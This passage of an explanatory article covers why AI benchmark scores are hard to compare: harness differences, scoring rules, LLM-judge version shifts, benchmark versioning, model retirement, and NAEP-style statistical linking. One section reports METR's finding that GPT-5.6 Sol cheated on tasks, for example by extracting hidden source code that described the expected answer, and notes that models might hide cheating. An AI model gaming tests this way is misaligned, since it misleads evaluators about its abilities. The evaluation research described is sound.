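| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best score on each harness gives the familiar pair, 62.7% and 99.9%. At equal effort the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. On the Standard harness, reasoning effort matters enormously, while on the Provider Adapter it hardly matters at all. Even the setting with no reasoning scores 34 points higher there than the maximum setting does on the Standard harness. If "none" really means that the model writes no private reasoning, there is nothing to retain, and most of the 61-point difference in that row must come from something else, perhaps compaction. (ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, so small differences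 in the table may be noise.)

Some of Astra's lead may also be due to a larger budget, if ARC Prize held earlier models to a spending limit. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run on the unpublished games to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more, from about $17,000 to about $50,000. Spending more did not raise Astra's own score, though. The run that scored 62.7% was the cheapest on the Standard harness, and the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level of effort.

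Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, after TNW had made the same mistake, that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the one used for Sol. So 55 of the 92 points between the published scores separate the models on the same harness, and the other 37 come from switching Astra to the Provider Adapter. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still remarkable, but Astra has saturated the benchmark only on the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, a later model could still gain 37 points.

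### The same conditions, or the best for each model?

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses separately because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. For coding agents, Epoch similarly considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do.

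Identical conditions are useful because they make it easier to identify why scores differ. If two models run in the same software and one scores 20 points higher, the difference comes from the models. If each runs in its own software, the difference may come from one company assigning more engineers to the harness. Engineers can also adjust the harness until the score goes up, and the Duke experiment shows how little of such a gain may carry over to a new task. ARC Prize also argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve these games with the minimal interface.

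On the other side, using the same software for every model may still handicap some more than others. A harness that discards private reasoning does much more harm to a model that doesn't write its plans into its visible notes than to one that does. By this argument, GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% on the public games mostly reflected a bad match between model and harness. Users could learn little from the score about the product they would get, and anyone using it to judge the model's capability would have underestimated that capability by a factor of three.

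Both arguments are sound, but the best conditions are much harder to determine. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has a harness that its developers say raises Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. ARC Prize has not verified that claim. If it is right, Opus 5 and Astra look equally good under the best conditions, although Astra scores twice as high as Opus 5 on the Standard harness. A model's "best conditions" score can also rise long after its release, whenever somebody writes better software for it.

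Chollet's compromise of allowing general-purpose settings avoids some of this, but people disagree about whether it is neutral. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. TNW replies, in effect, that it uses documented features any developer can call. Both are partly right, because anyone can use those features with OpenAI's models, but a rival has to build an equivalent for its own model. Live Science also relays a warning that Astra's records rely on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't support that for ARC-AGI-3, since it mentions only the handling of reasoning and long conversations.

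Either rule can work for a trend line if the analyst uses it throughout. A single fixed harness shows how models improve at working in that harness, but it may understate recent progress if developers increasingly train their models for features the harness lacks. Using the best available setup at each date shows how complete systems improve, including their scaffolds. If the analyst switches rules partway through, the line shows neither kind of improvement.

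In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified runs. Its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly. Epoch gave the benchmark a new version number, re-evaluated key models and removed the older results from the default graph. The graph therefore covers a shorter history, because it leaves out models that Epoch did not rerun.

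Companies also change the conditions behind scores they have already published. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found, according to TNW, that five figures had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell, and the company said it was looking into reverting the change. Anyone comparing the two models would have got different results from the morning and evening versions of the table.

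### Who or what counts as correct

Even when the model, tasks and harness stay the same, the score depends on what the scorer accepts. SWE-bench Verified accepts a patch if it passes the software tests, but a project's maintainers also care about code quality and whether the patch breaks something else. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches and found that they would not have merged many of those that passed the tests. Human review is not a fixed standard either. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that projects had already merged, so METR reports the models' results as a percentage of that human baseline.

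The rule matters most when a model gets the right result in a forbidden way. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in its standard agent scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task prohibits. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

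| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

One decision about scoring separates two estimates for GPT-5.6, 11.3 hours and 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the lower estimate puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the higher one is nearly seven working weeks. The estimates differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings, which is roughly 20 months of progress at the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated in January.

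Counting cheating as failure probably makes the result too low as a measure of ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

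Keeping to the usual rule can still distort the trend. If newer models cheat more often, the rule counts more of their attempts as failures, and the trend line flattens even if their ability keeps rising. If they get better at hiding their cheating, some of it counts as success and the line becomes too steep. METR suspects that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so changing the scaffold could change the horizon in this way too.

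METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but it means GPT-5.6 Sol can't serve as independent evidence that the trend continued.

Evaluators can also change a scoring rule in a way that deliberately favours newer models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a new method that uses every turn of a conversation that can be judged, so that a model gets credit for doing things right the first time. Arena made the change because the newest models need fewer corrections and the old score didn't reflect that. The new method may well be a better measure, but it will widen the gap between old and new models. Arena has promised to publish backfilled scores under the new method, which would show readers how much the gap widens.

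### When the scorer is a model

Many benchmarks need a second model to judge the answers because no short program can. The benchmark's owner may be unable to keep that judge unchanged, since companies update and retire their models.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, documented what can happen. They took machine-learning research proposals whose strengths and defects human reviewers had already assessed, and had an old and a new version of a judge score the same texts with the same prompt. When they replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new judge gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed. (With so many ties, a "top 30%" is largely arbitrary.)

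A tester could easily have missed this, because all the responses had the right format and the new judge wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, by about half a standard deviation, whereas its predecessor had listed more for the sound ones. The new judge failed at turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and on a set of code reviews the same judge still distinguished good from bad.

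In two other replacements, Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and Gemma 4 appeared stricter than Gemma 3, though on the larger pool of proposals the difference could have been chance. Newer judges aren't reliably harsher, so a tester can't correct for a replacement by assuming which way scores will shift.

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a text x as

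score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives each quality, b is its general leniency, and g is the function that turns the total into a score. If only b changes, the ranking stays the same and the tester can convert old scores into new ones. If w changes, some texts swap places in the ranking, and the tester has to score everything again because no conversion can restore the order. If g becomes flat, as it did in effect with Mistral, the scores contain almost no information and the tester shouldn't use that judge. Zhang and Yang propose identifying which case applies with about 200 trial judgments on texts of known quality. They set the thresholds for this check after seeing much of their data, but the check then gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of judges.

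Switching to a newer judge model breaks comparability with earlier scores and may not improve the judging. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human verdicts on four datasets. Accuracy clearly improved between the two smallest Qwen3 models, but no later step in size, and no step between successive MiniMax releases, brought a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. Even the latest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers appeared in reverse order. Two judges with the same accuracy may also be wrong about different answers, so equal accuracy doesn't make them interchangeable.

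The safest repair is to keep every model's answers and have the new judge grade them all, old and new. This is much cheaper than rerunning the models, and it works even for models that no longer exist. A judge suited to today's answers may grade older, weaker ones badly, but *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) offers some reassurance. Judges trained on strong models' answers graded weak models' answers about as well as judges trained on the weak answers did, though less accurately than they graded strong ones. In a benchmark like tau-bench, a second model plays the user. If the owner replaces that model, stored answers are not enough, because the conversations would have gone differently, and every agent has to be retested.

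## How are evaluations versioned, and when must older models be tested again?

Anyone comparing an old score with a new one needs to know whether the evaluation changed in between. Its owners usually record such changes with a version number. Two scores with the same version number should differ only because of the models, the settings each tester chose, and chance. This holds only if the owners have correctly judged which changes can affect scores.

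### A number for comparability and a letter for the interface

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires every task to carry a version of the form N-X, such as 3-A. N goes up whenever a change could give the same model a different score, such as a new prompt template, an edit to the dataset or scoring logic, or a bug fix that affects results. X goes up when a change could break the code that runs the task, such as renaming a setting from max_toks to max_tokens. If only the letter differs, old and new scores remain comparable. Every new version also needs a changelog entry.

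Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses the example of MLE-bench, a benchmark that tests agents on past machine-learning competitions. On 19 February 2026, version 3-A dropped a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit per item to six minutes and let users set the processor and memory. The number changed from 3 to 4 because a model may produce better work with more time, and the letter presumably changed from A to B because of the new options.

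The guide gives these scores, which are illustrative and not results to cite:

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

Someone who tests GPT-4o, upgrades the software and then tests GPT-5 sees a gain of 4.6 points. Within version 4 the gain is 3.5 points, and within version 3 it is 3.1. The rest comes from the longer time limit. (With standard errors of 4 to 7 points, all of these gaps could be noise anyway.)

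A change from version 3 to version 4 shows that scores may have shifted, but not by how much. The shift could be one point or thirty, in either direction, and only new runs can measure it.

### Backfilling or freezing

When N differs between two scores, the guide gives two remedies. The tester can backfill, which means running the older models on the new version, or freeze the evaluation, which means installing the old version and running the new model on it.

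Backfilling gives every model the benefit of the corrections, but an owner with 20 models on a leaderboard has to run all 20 again each time N goes up. Models that are no longer available can't be rerun, and these are usually the oldest ones, which affect the slope of a trend line most. METR, for example, re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

Freezing a benchmark takes less work because the tester runs only the new model, and the old scores stay valid even if nobody can run the old models any more. But freezing also preserves known faults. Had Epoch AI frozen the first version of FrontierMath, its wrong answer keys would still be lowering scores. A time limit that was generous for GPT-4o may also cut off a model that reasons at length. Users also want to know how the new model does on the corrected tasks, so the tester often runs it on both versions.

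Backfilling, which means running older models on the new version, is better while the older models that matter are still available. Freezing the old version works best for a short transition, in which evaluators run a few models on both versions to measure how much the change affected their scores.

### Reuse, regrade or run again

Under the Inspect Evals scheme, a corrected scorer and a longer time limit both raise N, although the first may need no new runs. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, instead classifies changes by how much of the old work remains usable. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* and the team's later release notes give these rules:

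| Change to a task | Examples | What happens to old runs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Documentation, fixing the version of an outside program | Reuse the results |
| Minor | Loosening a scorer that was too strict, closing a loophole | Regrade the saved outputs |
| Major | New instructions, data, tools or time limits | Run the agents again |

Regrading works only if the scorer runs in a separate environment from the agent and needs only the saved files. Each task has its own version, and the benchmark's version goes up by the largest version change in any task. The team's software, Harbor, compares the stored runs with the new version and determines which to reuse, regrade or repeat.

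Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and its owner has run 20 models five times on each task, for a total of 10,000 runs, or 100 per task. In the new version, 80 tasks are unchanged or patched, 12 have minor changes and 8 have major ones. The owner reuses 8,000 runs, regrades 1,200 and repeats 800. Without versions for individual tasks, the owner would have to repeat all 10,000. The owner should repeat every run on the eight tasks with major changes, not just the failed runs, because retrying only the failures would raise scores even if the tasks hadn't changed.

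How much retesting the scheme avoids depends on the type of change. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. The team called it 4.0 rather than 3.1 because time and memory are part of the agent's environment, which makes changing them a major change. If most tasks previously had a different limit, few old results could be reused. Removing a task takes much less work, since the owner can leave it out of the stored results and recalculate the averages.

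### Frequent updates or a frozen test

The Terminal-Bench team argues that owners should maintain benchmarks like software, with frequent releases. The median task in version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, so nobody can see at a glance whether it is correct. Many faults are found only when a new agent tries a solution the task's author had not thought of. The team says that owners usually leave such faults unfixed until models have saturated the sound tasks, and then everyone abandons the benchmark.

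Faults in Terminal-Bench, like those in FrontierMath, did little harm to the ranking but much more to any trend that mixes versions. Version 2.1, released in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026), fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. One task's instructions specified PostgreSQL, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect of the same database language. Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on both versions in *Benchmarks as Software*. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order).

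One argument for freezing a test is that readers quote scores without the version, so every new version gives them another chance to compare scores that aren't comparable. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on that version, which is now archived. The team says models still have a lot of room to improve on version 4.0, so a lower score there would not mean that models had got worse. An owner who edits a test after seeing the results can also change what it measures. Two of the eight tasks left out of 4.0 were dropped because the latest models solved them in all five attempts. Dropping them helps to separate the best models, but a benchmark that keeps losing its easiest tasks gets harder, so models can improve while their scores stay the same.

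However, an agent benchmark can change even if its owner doesn't edit it. The team had fixed the software environments of version 2.0 in advance, but nine tasks still broke because they relied on internet resources that changed after release. MLE-bench lost one of its competitions in a similar way. Fixing the files doesn't keep such tests the same, so frequent updates are the better policy, provided the owner updates the old results to match each time. A set of multiple-choice questions has no such dependencies, and its owner has little reason to change it except to correct errors.

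### Can small patches add up?

A patch is supposed to leave scores unchanged, but owners can rarely check this. On the benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, run-to-run variation alone gives a model's score a standard error of up to sqrt(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. A patch that raised scores by half a point would be too small to detect, but ten such patches would raise them by 5 points. If each patch were equally likely to raise or lower scores by half a point, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical total shift would be about 1.6 points.

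The errors may tend to go in the same direction, because people who take a test are quick to notice when it rejects a correct solution but have less reason to report that it accepted a wrong one. Many of the 28 fixes in Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from users, and Z.AI, which develops models, contributed to 11. Most of the agents the team compared scored higher after the fixes. The team does guard against accepting wrong solutions, by telling an agent to cheat and checking that it fails.

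Reusing results makes such a shift harder to see. Older models keep their scores from before the patches, while each new model takes the patched test, so the patches' effect on scores is counted as progress. For example, the team classes locking an outside program to one version as a patch. If that program had already changed since the first models took the test, the old and new results come from different conditions, and the patch makes the later conditions permanent.

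The owner can check for this by occasionally running a few older models on the whole current version and comparing the results with the scores carried forward. If the difference is larger than noise, some of the patches (or something outside the benchmark) changed the scores. The check requires older models that are still available in their original form.

### Models that nobody outside can run again

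No versioning scheme helps once a developer has withdrawn a model. Seven of the models that METR measured on both versions of its time-horizon suite show how fast this happens. These are the dates on which the developers' own services stop offering them, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, with the dates for GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI's November list:

| Model | Retirement date |
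|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 26 March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 23 October 2026 at the latest |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 |

By January 2027, a year after it published its comparison, METR will need special access to run any of these seven models on another new suite.

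Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models and three for specialised variants, but may withdraw a preview model with about two weeks' notice. Both companies may make exceptions. OpenAI, for example, can act faster for safety or legal reasons, and it sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists only the earliest date on which each model could be retired. Other companies that host these models may keep them available for longer, but switching hosts changes the test conditions.

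Anthropic recognises that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promises to keep the weights of all its public models for as long as the company exists. It doesn't keep them all running because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* offers that model to researchers on request after its retirement, but doesn't commit to doing the same for others. Anthropic could therefore in principle run its older models on a new version of a benchmark, but outsiders can't count on being able to do so.

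A request to a retired Claude model returns an error, so the tester can see that something is wrong. Google sometimes substitutes another model instead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, and since 8 October it has automatically sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tester who goes back to test Gemini 3.7 Flash by name would now record the newer model's score under the older model's name. Google Cloud says that requests for a retired model on its own platform typically fail.

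A model may still be available after the settings used to test it are gone. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July. To repeat a Claude run that used a particular temperature, a tester needs an older version of the interface and a model that still accepts the setting.

Model retirement also affects much of the research literature. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In its 2026 count, 41.6% involved a model with a confirmed retirement date within two years of publication. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers tried to query the study's 15 models again, but the host had withdrawn ten. Four of those ten had been in the study's main ranking of eight models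 and were withdrawn a month after the measurements.

One of the four was Gemma 3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that open weights make a stable version possible but don't guarantee one, since a developer can still update or withdraw the files. A tester who wants to use such a model in ten years has to keep a copy. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that every study include at least one open model, so that part of it stays repeatable. This only partly helps with a trend line, because a new version of the test may change an open model's score by a different amount than it changes the scores of the leading closed models.

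Saved outputs limit how much is lost when a model retires. Suppose five of the 20 models in the worked example have retired. The owner can still reuse or regrade their saved runs on 92 tasks, and can't do only the 200 new runs on the eight tasks with major changes. If a retired model solved 46 of the 92 tasks, its score on all 100 tasks in the new version must lie between 46% and 54%. The owner can publish that range, compare all the models on the 92 tasks, or use statistical linking to estimate the missing part. A better option is to run the model on the new version before the developer shuts it down, as METR did with o1-preview.

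### What a result must carry to be usable later

A benchmark's version number doesn't cover everything that affects a score. Buchanan and colleagues found that replacing the Codex agent with one called Terminus 2 lowered the same OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points, though both scores were on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the time limit caused it, not the model's ability.

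EvalEval, a group of researchers who work on reporting standards for evaluations, asks testers to disclose their main settings, and the software-engineering study adds the interface version and the date of access. With what versioning itself requires, a usable record contains:

- the exact model, its host, the version of the interface and the date of the run
- the benchmark, its version and the set of items
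- the harness and scaffold, their versions, and what they do when a conversation gets too long
- the temperature, reasoning effort, limits on output and time, and number of attempts
- the scorer and its version, the metric and the standard error
- the prompt, output and score for every item

The last point matters most for repairs, because regrading requires the outputs and a paired comparison requires the score on each item. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a system that stores all three and links each run to the exact code revision.

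Most published results contain much less. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, collected more than 200,000 results in 31 formats and converted them to a common one. Averaged over the formats, this is how often some of the details are present:

| Detail | Share of results |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the error estimate | 30% |
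| Host | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output tokens | 23% |

This average gives every format the same weight, however many results it contains. The host is missing from 98% of individual results. The common format can't fill these gaps. It leaves the host and run date optional because requiring them would have excluded most existing results. Rerunning the evaluations would cost up to $370,000, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and that estimate excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs.

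Batzner and colleagues also used detailed records to find causes of score differences that average scores alone would not have revealed. They ran three models again on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of evaluations, and compared the results with the official ones item by item. Most scores agreed. On one benchmark, though, the same recipe had selected different items because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. On another, the official record for one model contained only empty answers, each scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and a low score above zero.

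## Can scores from different versions be put on one scale?

When a benchmark changes after some older models have been retired, those models cannot be run on the new version. The alternative is linking, a statistical method that uses items or models shared by two tests to place the scores from both on one scale. School testers have used linking for decades because, by the time a new test is ready, the pupils who took the old one are older and have learned more, so retesting them cannot show how they would have scored originally.

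### The reading scores that fell too far

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 to compare each cohort with earlier ones. Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores fell steeply for 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly for 13-year-olds. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, quotes NAEP's director as saying that if the drop were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". Other test publishers and state officials had seen no such decline, so NAEP held back the results.

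NAEP's staff checked for errors in the statistics and sampling, and considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing had affected the results. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They couldn't rule out the many changes in how NAEP had given the test, or estimate the effect of those changes from existing data. When two AI models take different versions of a benchmark, evaluators likewise lack an estimate of how much the difference between versions affected the scores.

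*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of 15 experts also blamed changes in the test. The panel noted that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more questions about their background, which may have hurt weaker readers most. It also suspected that the 1984 average for 17-year-olds was too high, because school reforms may have temporarily increased the number of dropouts.

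One panel member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued that the declines were real and that schools had harmed weak 9-year-old readers by moving away from phonics, the teaching of reading through the sounds of letters. The chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

To settle the question, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of pupils in 1988. The samples came from the same population in the same year, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the tests. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The rest of the apparent fall probably came about because NAEP had moved the 1984 questions within the booklets and put different questions around them. Chall was right that there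 had been a decline, but it was small, and a change in teaching would hardly have reversed itself in two years.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) is the source of a maxim that testers still quote: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." According to the next sentence, which people quote less often, nobody can follow this rule precisely in practice.

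AI testers usually give a model each item in a fresh conversation, so the order of the items rarely matters. But the anomaly shows that reusing the same questions isn't enough to keep a test the same. A new harness or system prompt changes the context of every item at once.

### A frozen series beside a changing one

After 1986, NAEP split its assessment in two. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how the long-term trend series kept the same booklets and procedures, while the main test could follow changes in teaching and in testing methods. The long-term series goes back to the early 1970s, and the main test's current trends begin in 1990 for mathematics and 1992 for reading.

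The two series don't quite agree. Beaton and Chromy (2010), in *NAEP Trends*, converted both to the same scale and estimated the gain over ten years from the data for 1990 to 2009:

| | Main test | Long-term series |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, elementary school | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Mathematics, middle school | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Mathematics, high school | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Reading, elementary school | 4.8 | 6.8 |
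| Reading, middle school | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Reading, high school | −4.9 | −2.7 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant, but the first is large. Young children's mathematics scores rose almost twice as fast on the main test as in the long-term series.

One possible reason is that the main test draws its sample by school grade and the long-term series by age. Beaton and Chromy therefore repeated the comparison using only pupils of the most common age in each grade and pupils in the most common grade at each age. The gap for elementary mathematics stayed about the same, at 14.2 points against 7.0. Adjusting for changes in the ethnic mix of pupils didn't remove it either.

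The content of the tests may explain more. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, cites a study that found the main test's questions more often require complex thinking, and he describes the long-term series as covering a fairly low-level, traditional part of the curriculum. If schools put more effort into the skills on the main test, pupils would have improved more on that test, and both trends could be accurate for the skills each test measures. But nobody has shown that this is the cause.

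Questions can also become easier or harder even when the test is frozen. Kolen cites a question about acid rain on NAEP's science test that became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because the news had covered the subject so much, and not necessarily because children had become better at science.

In 2004 NAEP also had to revise the long-term series, partly because the law required accommodations for pupils with disabilities. It gave the old and new versions to separate samples in the same year, in what it calls a bridge study. The average reading score of 9-year-olds was 219 on the old version and 216 on the new one. But the score at the 10th percentile (the level that a tenth of pupils fall below) was 7 points lower on the new version, 162 instead of 169, while the score at the 90th percentile was only 1 point lower, 263 instead of 264. The new rules brought in pupils whom NAEP had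 previously excluded, which mostly affected the lower end. Adding 3 points to every new score would therefore have been too little for weak readers and too much for strong ones. NAEP published both results for 2004 and started a new trend line.

### Anchors and the item response model

Linking two tests depends on anchors, which are questions or test-takers that the tests share. When different groups take the two tests, their results on the shared questions show how much the groups differ in ability. When the same people or models take both tests, their results show how much the tests differ in difficulty. NAEP has relied heavily on shared questions. Haertel reports 71 shared reading questions for 17-year-olds in 1980, 53 in 1984 and 87 in 1988.

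Giving both versions to the same test-takers is easier in AI than in schools, because a model doesn't get tired and normally doesn't remember the first test when it takes the second. METR's two task suites share many tasks, and METR measured some models on both, so the suites have both kinds of anchor.

The usual tool for linking is item response theory, which predicts whether a particular test-taker will answer a particular item correctly. A common version of the model is

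P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here P(correct) is the probability of a correct answer, exp is the exponential function, ability is a single number for the test-taker, and difficulty is a number on the same scale for the item. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a is 1, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one three units above has a 95% chance.

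The model depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. The scale therefore has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, because we could double all the abilities and difficulties, halve all the values of a, and get the same predictions. Fitting the model to two tests separately gives two scales with unrelated zeros and units. The anchors let us convert one scale to the other.

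The same formula also shows why it helps to convert percentages to log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are P/(1 − P), so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they equal a × (ability − difficulty). If a new version of a test is harder by the same amount for every model, each model's log-odds therefore fall by the same amount, but the drop in its percentage score depends on its starting score.

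### A worked example

Suppose models A and B have scores on both versions of a benchmark, and the newer model C has a score only on version 2. We treat each test as a single item, which is an approximation because real items differ in difficulty.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Log-odds, version 1 | Log-odds, version 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 25% | −0.41 | −1.10 | −0.69 |
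| Model B | 60% | 43% | 0.41 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| Model C | not run | 60% | | 0.41 | |

Both anchors' log-odds fall by about 0.69 on version 2, so version 2 halves the odds of a correct answer. To convert C's score to version 1, we add 0.69 to its log-odds of 0.41. The result is 1.10, which corresponds to a score of 75%. This conversion doubles C's odds from 3:2 to 3:1.

Adding the average loss of 16 percentage points instead would give C 76%, which is almost the same. But a model with 90% on version 2 would get an impossible 106%, while the log-odds scale gives it 95%.

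The link between the versions is also uncertain. If each version has 200 items and we treat all the results as independent, the average shift has a standard error of about 0.15. The 95% interval for the shift runs from about 0.40 to 0.98, so C's score on version 1 could be from 69% to 80%, before we allow for noise in C's own result.

The agreement between A and B is a useful check, because a single correction would be wrong if their shifts differed by more than chance. Shifts should differ between models in FrontierMath's revision. Under the simple formula for wrong answer keys, correcting the keys raises a weak model's score from 6% to 10% and a strong model's from 54% to 90%. These are log-odds increases of 0.6 and 2.0. An analyst who measured the shift only on the weak model and applied it to the strong one would predict 67% instead of 90%. The right conversion for wrong keys is to divide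 the old score by the share of sound items. Analysts therefore need to know why scores changed, and should choose anchors that cover the whole range of ability.

### When the anchors have seen the old test

Suppose that A and B had seen some of version 1's items in training, and that they would otherwise have scored 30% and 50% on it. Version 2 is new, so their scores on it are not inflated. The true shifts in log-odds are then −0.25 for A and −0.28 for B, which means version 2 is only slightly harder than version 1. Adding the correct average of 0.27 to C's log-odds gives 66%, not 75%.

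The contaminated link makes version 2 look much harder than it is, so every score we convert from version 2 comes out too high. We can't detect this by checking that A and B agree, because both anchors have the same fault.

The effect of the error depends on which models we compare. C's lead over A is nearly correct, because it comes from uncontaminated scores on version 2. But suppose a fourth model, D, scored 70% on version 1 without having seen any of the items. The faulty link gives C 75% on the version 1 scale, which puts it ahead of D, when C should have 66% and be behind. Similarly, a trend line will be too steep if its older models were less contaminated than the anchors.

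Common items can fail in a similar way. If version 2 keeps 50 old items as anchors and newer models have trained on them, those models' scores on the shared items overstate their ability, which makes the new items look harder than they are. The acid rain question had the same effect on a small scale, except that the pupils had learned about acid rain from the news.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

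Linking dozens of benchmarks across several generations of models is a much larger problem than linking two versions of one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for the larger problem, developed at Epoch AI with co-authors and funding from Google DeepMind. Epoch publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version of the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

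The method applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, defined as the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%. The slope, α_b, is how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. It is steeper when the benchmark's items are closer to each other in difficulty.

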